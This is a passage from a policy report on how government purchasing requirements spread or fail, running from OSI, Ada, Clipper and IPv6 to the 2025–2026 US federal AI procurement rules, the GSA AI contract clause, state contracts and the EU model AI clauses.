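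In 1991, the first full year of the requirement, customers worldwide spent $1.2 billion on TCP/IP products and $550 million on OSI products, according to US Commerce Department estimates in NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992). NIST still expected OSI to replace TCP/IP, and told agencies making sizeable additions to a TCP/IP network to buy equipment that could support both.

OSI had so many governments behind it that a lack of public demand does not convincingly explain its failure. The standard was not ready, as the parts that covered routing, network management and directories were still incomplete in August 1990. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) attributes this to a process in which any interested party could take part and every detail was open to dispute. Telephone engineers and computer engineers disagreed about the basic design, so the committee included both designs as options,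 which made OSI larger and more complicated. Meanwhile the US government, which was telling agencies to buy OSI products, had subsidised the rival TCP/IP by paying for its inclusion in a popular version of the Unix operating system.

An earlier mandate had worked much better. On 1 January 1983, the Defense Department's research agency stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, the ARPANET, and its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. That rule governed what people used, and the agency controlled the network, so contractors could not comply by buying the software and leaving it unused.

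By 1993 officials could see that agencies were buying more and more TCP/IP despite the rule, and NIST chartered a panel of nine federal employees to reconsider it. Medin, a member of the panel, reported in NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides* that US organisations commenting on the panel's draft favoured it by two to one, while comments from abroad opposed it by three to one. He expected networks to converge through "market forces, not Government fiat". The Federal Register's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) announced the end of the requirement in May 1995, allowing agencies to choose among open standards, including TCP/IP.

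### The Ada programming language

The Defense Department created Ada in the 1970s as a common programming language for its mission-critical software, including software built into weapons. It required Ada for new software from 1987, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review requested by the department. Ada competed mainly with languages that commercial programmers already used, such as C.

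A developer who wanted to use a language other than Ada needed a waiver, but many evidently didn't bother to get one. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, had always supported the mandate, but that neither he nor any other Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who ignored it.

Ada's backers had hoped it would spread, but few programmers used it outside military and other safety-critical work. The Council advised the department to keep the requirement for weapons and other warfighting software, let developers of other software choose their own language, and spend $15 million a year on maintaining Ada. The department ended the general mandate in 1997.

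A programming language is much harder to spread through purchasing than a feature such as an activity log. A company can switch a log off for customers who don't want it, but it would have to rewrite its existing product in Ada to sell the same Ada program to everyone. Few companies would do that for one customer, even a very large one. The National Research Council also found that weapons software and popular commercial software often have different basic requirements. Private customers therefore had less reason to pay for the reliability that Ada was meant to provide.

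An AI developer whose private customers are content with its existing model might likewise refuse to train a different one for the government.

The mandate may even have damaged Ada's reputation. Jerry Rudisin, a vice president at Rational Software, told Keller, a trade journalist, that relaxing it could help the language because many engineers were hostile to a language they were forced to use. That is one executive's opinion, and hostility alone would hardly explain why commercial programmers, who were free to choose, also stayed away. A requirement can still suit the buyer when the market does not follow it, as with Ada, which the Council wanted to keep mandatory for the systems in which errors were most dangerous.

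### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a chip called Clipper that would encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep copies of the secret keys, an arrangement called key escrow, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The White House called the scheme "a voluntary program" (quoted in ACM 1994).

The government tried to create a market by ordering the first products itself. AT&T made a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone, and the FBI bought about 9,000 of the Clipper version at roughly $1,000 each. Companies could rarely get a licence to export strong encryption, but as a second inducement the government promised that they could export products with key escrow. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, describes this as a carrot next to the stick of export control.

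Agencies already had to use an older encryption standard, DES, unless they formally waived it. The Clipper standard, NIST (1994), let them specify key escrow without a waiver but did not require them to, whereas agencies had needed a waiver to avoid GOSIP. During the public comment period, NIST received two letters in favour of the Clipper standard and 300 against.

The government was the only major customer for AT&T's device. Most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's notes to the photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. He mentions both the high price and the escrow feature. AT&T had originally designed the device with DES, which shows that a seller had to change little to make a version without escrow.

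The required feature made the product worse for many private customers. If those customers would pay 5% less for a product with escrow, a company with $9.8 billion in annual private sales would lose $490 million a year by adding escrow to every product. A separate version for the government would cost far less, but most companies did not build one.

*A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations for the wider failure of key escrow: growing public knowledge of cryptography, court challenges to encryption rules, disagreement within the government, and companies' fear of losing business abroad. It notes that earlier studies offer little guidance on how much each mattered. The fear of lost sales bears most directly on purchasing, because it applied to every product a company might sell with the chip inside. A hospital might likewise avoid an AI system with an audit hook if it thought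 a government agency could use the hook to read patients' records.

### Deadlines for IPv6

Every device that communicates over the internet needs a numerical address. The older system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and by 1992 NIST was warning that they were running out. In 1996, internet engineers defined a replacement, IPv6, with a far larger supply. The two systems are not directly compatible, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to run both for years.

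OMB first told agencies in 2005 to move to IPv6 by June 2008, according to Nextgov's *OMB to Agencies* (2020). A 2010 memorandum set new deadlines of 2012 for public websites and email, and 2014 for internal software that communicates with public servers. It also restated the requirement that the network technology agencies bought meet a federal IPv6 profile and testing programme, as eWeek's *White House Sets IPv6 Adoption Timeline for Federal Agencies* reported. The purchasing rule allowed an agency's chief information officer to waive this requirement.

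In 2013, five years after the first deadline, IPv6 carried about 1% of global internet traffic, according to Russell. Agencies had no strong reason to hurry, because their existing addresses still worked and switching brought few immediate benefits while most of the internet used IPv4.

The next memorandum, OMB (2020), put more emphasis on use. By fiscal year 2023, new federal systems had to be IPv6-enabled when deployed, and agencies had to plan to phase out IPv4. According to *OMB IPv6 Mandate* (DeMar, 2021), 20% of each agency's network equipment had to operate on IPv6 alone by the end of fiscal year 2023, 50% a year later and 80% by 30 September 2025. Many agencies missed that last deadline too, according to *If Not Now, When?*, an HSToday opinion article by someone who had worked on a framework for the policy.

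IPv6 itself has done much better than the deadlines for adopting it. By 2025 more than 40% of Google's users were reaching its services over IPv6. Federal purchasing probably contributed little to this growth. The argument for the 2020 targets, as Nextgov quoted it, was that mobile networks and data centres were already moving to IPv6 alone and the government had to keep pace. Purchase conditions may have encouraged manufacturers to include IPv6 in their equipment earlier, but nobody seems to have measured this. As with the sleep modes of the 1990s, buyers did not necessarily turn the feature on.

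### What the successes had in common

Waivers can't explain why these mandates failed and others succeeded, because Clinton's Energy Star order also let agency heads exempt purchases, and manufacturers still complied. Easy waivers do more damage when the required product is worse than its rival, because buyers then want the waivers. Weak enforcement of Ada and GOSIP was probably as much a result of their unpopularity as a cause of their failure.

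The government's share of a market does not reliably predict whether other buyers will adopt what it requires. The Defense Department was the dominant buyer of weapons software, but its requirement to use Ada did not lead banks to adopt the language. The Orange Book allows a closer comparison because the same buyers backed all of its requirements. Its C2 audit trail became common in commercial systems, while its secrecy labels did not.

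Companies could add the audit trail, sleep mode and Microsoft's accessibility interface to products their customers already wanted, without taking anything away. Each was also useful to a single buyer. Sleep mode saves electricity on one computer even if no one else has it, whereas a network protocol is only useful for reaching others who have it too. Adopting Ada or OSI meant replacing something that already worked, and adopting Clipper meant accepting a risk that buyers could avoid by choosing another product.

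An activity log looks promising by this test, as long as it records what the customer wants to know and the customer controls who reads it. Faithful self-explanation looks more like OSI in 1990, because a government would be requiring something sellers do not yet know how to supply.

This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and the selection is probably biased. Simcoe and Toffel could study green buildings because enough private developers had registered them. When a feature never reaches the private market, researchers have no private adoption to measure. Conspicuous failures still attract attention, especially when they provoke a public fight, as Clipper did. The mandates most likely to go unstudied are the uncontroversial ones that sellers met with a government-only version.

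One way to reduce this bias would be to start from a complete list of requirements and trace what happened to each one. The federal information processing standards, which include GOSIP (number 146) and Clipper (number 185), would be a reasonable place to start. The notice that ended the GOSIP mandate also revised number 179, a network management standard that has received far less attention in the literature. Until someone does this, the known cases can't be used to estimate how often mandates fail, though they can suggest why.

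| Condition | GOSIP | Ada | Clipper | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small government share | Unclear, as many governments required OSI | Only outside defence | Yes, of the wider market for encryption | Probably |
| Private buyers did not want the feature | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, and many feared it | At first |
| Immature standard | Yes | No | Partly, as it worked only in hardware | No |
| Easy waivers | Yes | Developers often skipped them | Not needed, as use was voluntary | Yes, and deadlines slipped |
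| Working rival | TCP/IP | Commercial languages | Encryption without escrow | IPv4 |

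## United States federal rules for buying AI

The federal rules for buying AI have three layers. President Trump set the aims in an executive order, OMB gave agencies instructions, and GSA wrote a contract clause that binds sellers. OMB mostly has agencies ask for documents. GSA's clause also requires a summary of the steps an AI system takes. GSA weakened that requirement considerably between its first draft in March 2026 and the final text, which took effect on 19 October.

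### OMB's memoranda and the order on "woke AI"

OMB issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI and requires impact assessments. M-25-22 governs how they buy it and contains the testing and monitoring terms that the benefits office would rely on.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. This exception gives developers some reason to publish the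 standing instructions they give a model, because a judgement that users can see may comply with the order.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), OMB memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, sets out how agencies are to apply the order. It covers any large language model an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product, but is optional for models under a free open-source licence. It does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too.

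Every new solicitation or order for a model must include terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should add the terms to existing contracts before exercising any option to extend them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

### What sellers must disclose

Under M-26-04, agencies must request at least four things from a seller:

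- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

These requests are close to what developers already provide. OMB notes that developers typically write the acceptable use policy and that few sellers produce all three kinds of card. The benefits office could collect everything on the list and still not know which files its assistant had opened for a particular applicant.

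An agency may ask a seller for further disclosures if its planned use of the model calls for them. These can include the standing instructions for how the model should respond when information is incomplete, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the methods and results of the seller's own bias tests. The agency can also ask whether any training took place outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulation. It can require a seller that did not develop the model to disclose the controls it added.

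The optional item closest to an activity log is a feature that makes the model cite its sources. That would show the benefits office where an answer came from, but not what else the assistant did. OMB also wants any extra request to focus on the two principles, so the office would have trouble using M-26-04 to justify demanding a record of every database query.

Where practicable, agencies should avoid terms that require a seller to disclose sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how it responds). The benefits office loses little without the weights, since it probably has no staff who could examine them, but their absence could matter more to a specialist examiner.

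OMB also tells agencies to take into account that the information a reseller can supply depends on the developer's cooperation. An agency can still favor sellers that disclose more if the solicitation lists disclosure among the factors for comparing offers.

### Terms that are "material" to payment

Vought advises agencies to state that the relevant disclosure terms are material to eligibility and payment. He says this is meant to support terminating a contract for default when the seller refuses to correct a violation.

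The label could also help in a fraud case, but under *Escobar* it would not be enough by itself, especially if the benefits office kept paying without receiving the system card. A false benchmark score would make a stronger case than a broken promise of neutrality, because a court can establish a test result more easily than it can decide whether an answer was ideological.

### The GSA clause in three texts

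GSA released the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026. According to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), GSA acted under M-25-22, which directed agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the draft appeared soon after federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

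GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered all AI capabilities and banned foreign AI systems. It gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose and prohibited systems from refusing requests because of the seller's discretionary policies.

It also kept a seller's software licence from overriding a requirement for logs, because GSA placed the clause in the schedule of items bought, which ranks highest in the contract. The final clause also prevails over conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

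GSA had planned to put the clause into Refresh 31, an update of its catalogue contract. On 19 March, after requests from industry, it extended the comment period from 20 March to 3 April and took the clause out of the update. GSA (2026) said it would consider all relevant comments but would not respond to them formally. The next update, on 4 June, also omitted the clause, according to Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32*.

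The second draft appeared on 17 June with a narrower title, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The official notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists concessions to sellers, including protection for trade secrets, a cap on liability, and written notice with a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) adds that GSA narrowed the government's licence and softened the ban on foreign AI.

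GSA issued the final text of the clause on 28 September in an updated version of memorandum RGO-2026-01. The July version did not contain the clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The technology writer Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes the clause's paragraphs on recorded steps, testing and model changes.

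The table compares the three texts. A dash marks a point that lawyers' and reporters' accounts leave unclear.

| Term | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for embedded commercial products and incidental functions | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
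| Summaries of intermediate steps | Required, with reasons and source links | Required | Required to the extent that the system performs and records the steps |
| Audit trail | Must contain the summary | – | Administrative audit trail available through a documented interface |
| Government-run tests | At any time, with tools the seller must provide | – | Right kept, but the seller owes only best efforts to provide tools |
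| Notice of model changes | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change | Required for material changes | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful material change |
| Access to successor models | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones | – | Same periods and same level of effort |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, then daily updates | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
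| Trade secrets | No exemption, but the government keeps documents confidential | Exempt from the duty to supply documents | – |
| Flow-down | Main contractor answers for the AI provider's compliance | Suppliers with defined roles, such as developer or operator | Suppliers that work on the model and handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
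| Liability cap | None on reasonable decommissioning costs | A cap | 25% of the affected order |

The liability cap limits how much a seller must pay towards removing a system after termination for cause. If the benefits office had placed a $400,000 order, the seller would owe at most $100,000.

The final clause is narrower than the March version but broader than OMB's M-25-22 in one respect. It expressly covers document and productivity tools if a language model is a material feature and the other conditions apply, whereas M-25-22 exempted common commercial products with embedded AI. The final clause doesn't cover AI that contractors use only internally.

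### A summary of recorded steps

Under the March draft, a system that used reasoning, retrieval or a series of actions had to summarise the steps between input and output. The summary had to include decision points, the reasons for choosing one model over another, and the sources used, with direct links and relevant excerpts. GSA wanted this information in the output itself, an audit trail and, where applicable, the user interface.

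The final paragraph on recorded steps requires less. According to Zava, the seller of an agentic system must provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions, model routing decisions, retrieval sources and human reviewers' access, but only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. Model routing means choosing which model handles a request, for example by sending simple cases to a cheaper one. The information must be available through a documented interface that other software can use, along with an administrative audit trail.

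GSA also wrote in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so the clause does not require one.

For one application, the summary might list four uploaded files, a query to the wage database, the cheaper model that handled the case, and an engineer at the seller who opened the record on Tuesday. The benefits office could use it to find out that the assistant never opened the applicant's tenancy agreement. But if the assistant opened the agreement and still reported "no proof of address", the office could not tell why from the summary.

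Because of the limit to recorded functions, the seller of a product that records little may owe only a short summary. Another allowance partly addresses this problem. If a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the seller may develop it on a best-effort basis and supply an interim means. It is unclear how this allowance affects the limit. The office might argue that missing records of database queries are a capability the seller must try to build, and the seller could reply that the clause covers only what its system records. Zava sensibly suggests that buyers retrieve a summary during a pilot and look for what is missing.

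These allowances also reduce the chance that the clause will improve products sold to other customers. A seller whose ordinary product already satisfies the clause has little reason to build a government-only version, but also little reason to improve the ordinary one. The first Energy Star limit was similarly lenient, but the EPA could tighten it by updating the label, whereas GSA would have to rewrite its clause or interpret it more strictly.

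The March draft counted logs as data outputs, so the government owned them. It required sellers to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, which is too short for an applicant who appeals a year later. It also required sellers to delete government data, including copies and backups, when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. The final clause has a similar deletion rule, so the benefits office should export its logs or tell the seller in writing to keep them before its contract ends.

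### Testing the system and its replacement

M-25-22 already lets agencies evaluate AI with their own data, but OMB didn't specify an interface for doing so. GSA's clause comes closer to requiring one. It lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, and the seller must make best efforts to supply the necessary tools and interfaces. Testing the deployed system matters because the seller's instructions and filters can make an assistant behave differently from the underlying model.

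The March draft let the government keep its benchmarks and methods secret from the seller, which would have made it harder to tune a model to the test. The government could still share results to help the seller fix faults.

According to Will, the tests may cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. The benefits office could use the interface to check whether surnames affect its assistant's sorting, but a political appointee could also use it to look for opinions the administration dislikes. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will in *'Hallelujah'* (2026) that she wanted agencies to test for bias but didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

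The seller must also report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety measures or makes the system less accurate or truthful. The seller has seven days to report the change after identifying it, so the warning may arrive after the change has affected applicants. A seller that rarely tests its product may not identify the change. This makes the government's own tests more valuable, especially if the office repeats them regularly.

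When a seller plans to replace a model, the evaluation period is supposed to let the agency compare the old and new versions side by side. The seller need only make "reasonable efforts" to provide that period, and often does not control the schedule. If another company decides when the model is retired, the seller must tell the agency within five business days of receiving that company's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

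Zava gives an example of the time available in practice. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 models on 30 November. A contractor that waited the full five business days would have told its agency by 7 October, leaving 54 days before the retirement. That is enough for a 30-day evaluation if the agency has its test cases ready and can use the successor model promptly.

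### Which suppliers the clause reaches

The June draft assigned duties by role. PubKGroup, a government contracting news service, lists the roles as developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. The draft also applied each role's duties to subcontractors in that role.

Nvidia objected to this approach. Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, wrote in a comment that Will quotes that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely agreed, and its final text removes the role definitions and limits "subcontractor" to firms that process, transmit or handle government data.

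If the benefits office's contractor downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer never sees benefits applications and has no duties under the clause. The contractor can still log the assistant's queries because it operates the software. But it can't use flow-down to make the developer supply unpublished test results, so the office may have to rely on what the developer has published.

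A developer that hosts the model itself handles government data, so the contractor must pass the clause on to it. The contractor must then show compliance through flow-down terms, subcontractors' statements and records of its own checks. GSA requires "best efforts" in vetting and overseeing these suppliers, whereas the standard in the June draft was "due diligence".

GSA treats foreign control separately. The June draft would have required contractors to make maximum use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and protected from foreign compulsion, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The final text exempts contractors from passing foreign-control terms down for "fully open" models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights, but not for open-weight models.

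### Objections that changed the text

The summer consultation drew more than 75 comments. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, highlighted complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others about the treatment of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles". Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

The objection most relevant to activity logs came from contractors that build products on other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) reported that these contractors could not compel the models' developers to disclose intermediate steps. The final version covers only steps that the system performs and records, and it makes an allowance for missing features. Both provisions largely answer the objection. GSA did not explain each change,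 so it may have had reasons other than the comments.

Several trade groups objected to duties on developers that publish models but do not host them. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to exclude these developers, and the Professional Services Council's *PSC Comments on GSA's Revised Draft GSAR Clause on LLM Data Safeguarding* (2026) called the flow-down duties for open-weight developers unworkable. The data-based definition of a subcontractor gives both groups much of what they wanted.

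The council also wanted GSA to phase the clause in, but GSA made it mandatory three weeks after publishing it. BSA, a software industry group, wanted a broader exception for commercial products and no coverage of retrieval mechanisms, but GSA included productivity tools in the scope and kept retrieval sources in the required summary.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, influenced the rules on data. The March draft let sellers treat technical information, such as token counts and processing times, as their own unless it contained government data or revealed "government usage context", a phrase the draft did not define. At GSA's listening session in July, Tillipman proposed asking whether a record is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether several records together could reveal this even if none does alone.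 GSA's final definition is very similar. Under it, technical records that reveal a surge in applications at the benefits office could need protection even if they contain no applicant's name.

GSA also removed most references to the unbiased AI principles. Sellers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must still supply documents about the principles on request. Tillipman told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, but that the executive order, which remains in force, limited what GSA could change. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the shorter wording left less room for political misuse but that an official could still use it to pressure a seller.

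GSA kept the features that let agencies monitor AI systems, but softened the most demanding ones by requiring only "best efforts" or by limiting them to what the system records. It also strengthened the suspension right, so agencies can now stop using a model at any time, not only after a performance problem. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the improvements but said that some terms could still keep technology companies out of the public market.

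### The November catalogue update and the clause's future

GSA planned to add the final clause to Refresh 34 of its catalogue contract, scheduled for 6 November 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Whether the update went ahead with the clause is unconfirmed. This matters because the clause does not automatically change existing contracts, which thousands of sellers already hold under the catalogue. Alston & Bird report that GSA also intended the June draft for its other government-wide contracts.

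The clause has been mandatory since 19 October for new GSA contracts within its scope. It is a class deviation, an official departure from the agency's regular purchasing rules, and GSA (2026) instructs its buyers to follow such text instead of the older rules. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments. No date for that process is known.

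Sellers can't be sure how long the requirements will last. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and a president can revoke the executive order at any time. GSA's clause is not in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and neither were the software security declarations that OMB cancelled in January 2026.

In the earlier example, a $20 million activity log is worth building if government sales earn the company $14 million a year and it can spread the cost over five years. If the company expects the requirement to last only two years, those sales must earn $20 million a year.

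The clause's monitoring terms may also be easier to waive than its terms on ideology. Executive Order 14319 supports the truthfulness and neutrality terms, and this protects them from the waiver for terms that conflict with customary commercial practice. The summary of recorded steps appears to rest only on OMB and GSA policy, so it lacks that protection.

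## AI contract terms in US states, Europe and other countries

GSA's clause does not cover US states' own contracts, even though states run unemployment insurance, Medicaid and other programmes in which an automated decision can take away people's income. Outside the federal government, most AI contract terms are optional templates, and there is little data on how many buyers use them.

### What 215 state contracts contain

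For their Federation of American Scientists policy article *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) examined 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They divided the contracts into 3,771 provisions and classified each by subject.

| Subject | Examples | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | Indemnities, events outside the parties' control | 77% | 2,900 |
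| Transparency | Audit rights, reporting duties | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity | Encryption, notice of breaches | 3.0% | 113 |
| Fairness and accountability | Bias testing, non-discrimination | 2.4% | 91 |

The article doesn't explain how the researchers assigned provisions to these categories or what the remaining 12% cover. It also doesn't quote any of the transparency terms. Some of them may have little to do with AI, since an ordinary right to inspect a contractor's accounts is also an audit right.

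The percentages are less worrying than they look, because an average contract in the sample has 17 or 18 provisions, so a single transparency provision would make up nearly 6% of them. One well-written clause could give an agency all the logs and tests it needs. It is more worrying that the sample has only about 200 transparency provisions in total, which is fewer than one per contract, so some contracts must have none.

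Michigan's experience is better evidence that these omissions matter. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. According to Kim and Kesari, the contract had no meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits, and neither did the $78 million contract for its replacement. Independent tests might have exposed the fault early, but they would have helped only if someone at the agency had acted on the results. An Idaho state agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits because it considered the formula a seller's trade secret.

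### One contract for many states

States often buy through a cooperative contract. A lead state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and other states and local governments can then use the contract without repeating the work. The main programme is ValuePoint, run by the National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO). Kim and Kesari also analysed a dataset of 621 state AI contracts from *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center. More than four fifths of those contracts came through ValuePoint, and the average contract lasted seven years.

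If the lead state forgets to require activity logs, dozens of other states may go without them for years. A good clause would spread just as easily, and sellers would have more reason to comply with it than with one state's demand. Suppose each of 20 states supplies 0.1% of revenue for the $10 billion company in the three-choice model. If a single state demanded a log, the company would give up $5 million of profit rather than spend $30 million adding it. Together the 20 states supply 2% of revenue and $100 million of profit, so the company would add the log to the product it sells to everyone.

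No such clause is in place. Kim and Kesari propose that, within 12 months, a NASPO working group write model AI clauses on topics including bias tests and explanations for high-risk decisions.

### California's orders on AI

California is a large enough buyer to matter on its own, but it has so far asked sellers for less than GSA does. California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 30 March, describes public procurement as one of the most powerful tools for shaping market behaviour. It gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. These companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

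In these certifications, companies would attest to their own policies. The order does not call for activity logs, explanations of outputs or access for testing. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the order also lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts. It is unconfirmed whether the state has adopted any of the certifications.

The order could also weaken federal pressure on sellers. If the federal government newly designates a company a supply-chain risk and California's chief information security officer finds the designation improper, the state will issue guidance to help its agencies keep buying from that company.

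California's later measures are regulation, but they could make purchase conditions easier to enforce. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a certification scheme for independent organisations that assess AI models. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the state to publish application criteria for the assessors by 1 May 2027. A benefits office that wanted an independent test could then choose from a list of certified assessors.

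In November, California went further and recommended mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If that becomes law, it will be harder to attribute later improvements in AI products to purchasing requirements.

### The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet

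The GovAI Coalition began because staff in San José got hesitant replies when they asked sellers about privacy and data use, and found that other public bodies had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, and the group published its first templates in March 2024. By June 2026 it had members in 900 government agencies.

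Its best-known template is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for sellers on topics such as training data, performance and independent evaluations. Each agency decides whether to require it. San José asks for one when its privacy office classifies a purchase as high-risk, and approves low-risk purchases without one.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that hundreds of sellers and more than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet. The coalition itself had collected only 39 completed sheets by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored how much each sheet disclosed, and the team also interviewed 19 sellers and public employees.

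The sheets were most informative about what a product was for, with 16 earning the top score. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. One seller wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned some way of measuring performance. None of the sellers that reported figures had tested on a public dataset, so an agency could not compare one product with another.

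The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, and sellers said they saw the form as a chance to advertise but also worried about legal risk and what competitors might learn. Some buyers were not very curious. One finance specialist in a city government said they cared only how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, not that it is accurate.

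The findings are more credible because the researchers had volunteered with the coalition and still reached an unflattering result. They do think the form is useful for starting a conversation. For example, if a seller claims to control bias through "a mandatory human review process", an agency can ask who does the reviewing.

Kim and Kesari want states to require fact sheets for winning and renewing a contract, under the rule "no test, no renewal". The renewal rule is the more valuable part of the proposal. Sellers of ordinary software already complete accessibility reports that buyers rarely check, and a compulsory FactSheet would probably be treated the same way unless agencies rejected empty ones.

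### The European model clauses

The European Commission's model clauses, by contrast, cover logs, explanation and audit. They are based on terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for buying algorithms. A Dutch lawyer drafted the September 2023 version, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023), and the Commission released the current version in March 2025. A buyer attaches the clauses to an ordinary contract that deals with price, delivery and liability.

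The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is the full version, for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits, so a European benefits office would probably need this version. The light version is for other AI systems. The Commission has published both in all EU languages, including the light version in Swedish as *Standardavtalsklausuler för offentlig upphandling av AI-system utan hög risk* (2025).

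| Feature | Full version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Automatic recording of events throughout the system's life | Same |
| Access to the log | Handover when the contract ends, with real-time access as an option | Same |
| Explanation of a particular output | Optional | Standard |
| Audit by the buyer | Once a year, and after any substantial modification | None, but the seller must supply evidence of compliance on request |
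| Quality management and conformity assessment | Required | None |

The handover rule is better for the benefits office than GSA's deletion rule. The seller must keep the logs it controls throughout the contract and deliver them at the end, so the office would still have its records when an applicant appeals. The clauses are less exact about what the log must contain. The log must provide a level of traceability "appropriate" to the system's purpose and record events that help identify risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A seller could argue that a routine query to a wage database is not such an event.

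Where the explanation duty applies, the seller must help the buyer clearly explain to affected people what role the AI system played in a decision. It must also supply the information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output, and let those people verify it. This duty is standard for lower-risk systems but optional for high-risk ones, possibly because the AI Act already gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions.

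An audit under the full version can include interviews with the seller's staff and visits to its premises. The buyer can hire an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor, and also pays the seller a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit reveals a breach. A seller that doesn't fix the defects by the buyer's deadline is in default. The clauses don't give the buyer an interface for running its own tests. Before delivery, the buyer can only require the seller to test the system in the buyer's environment.

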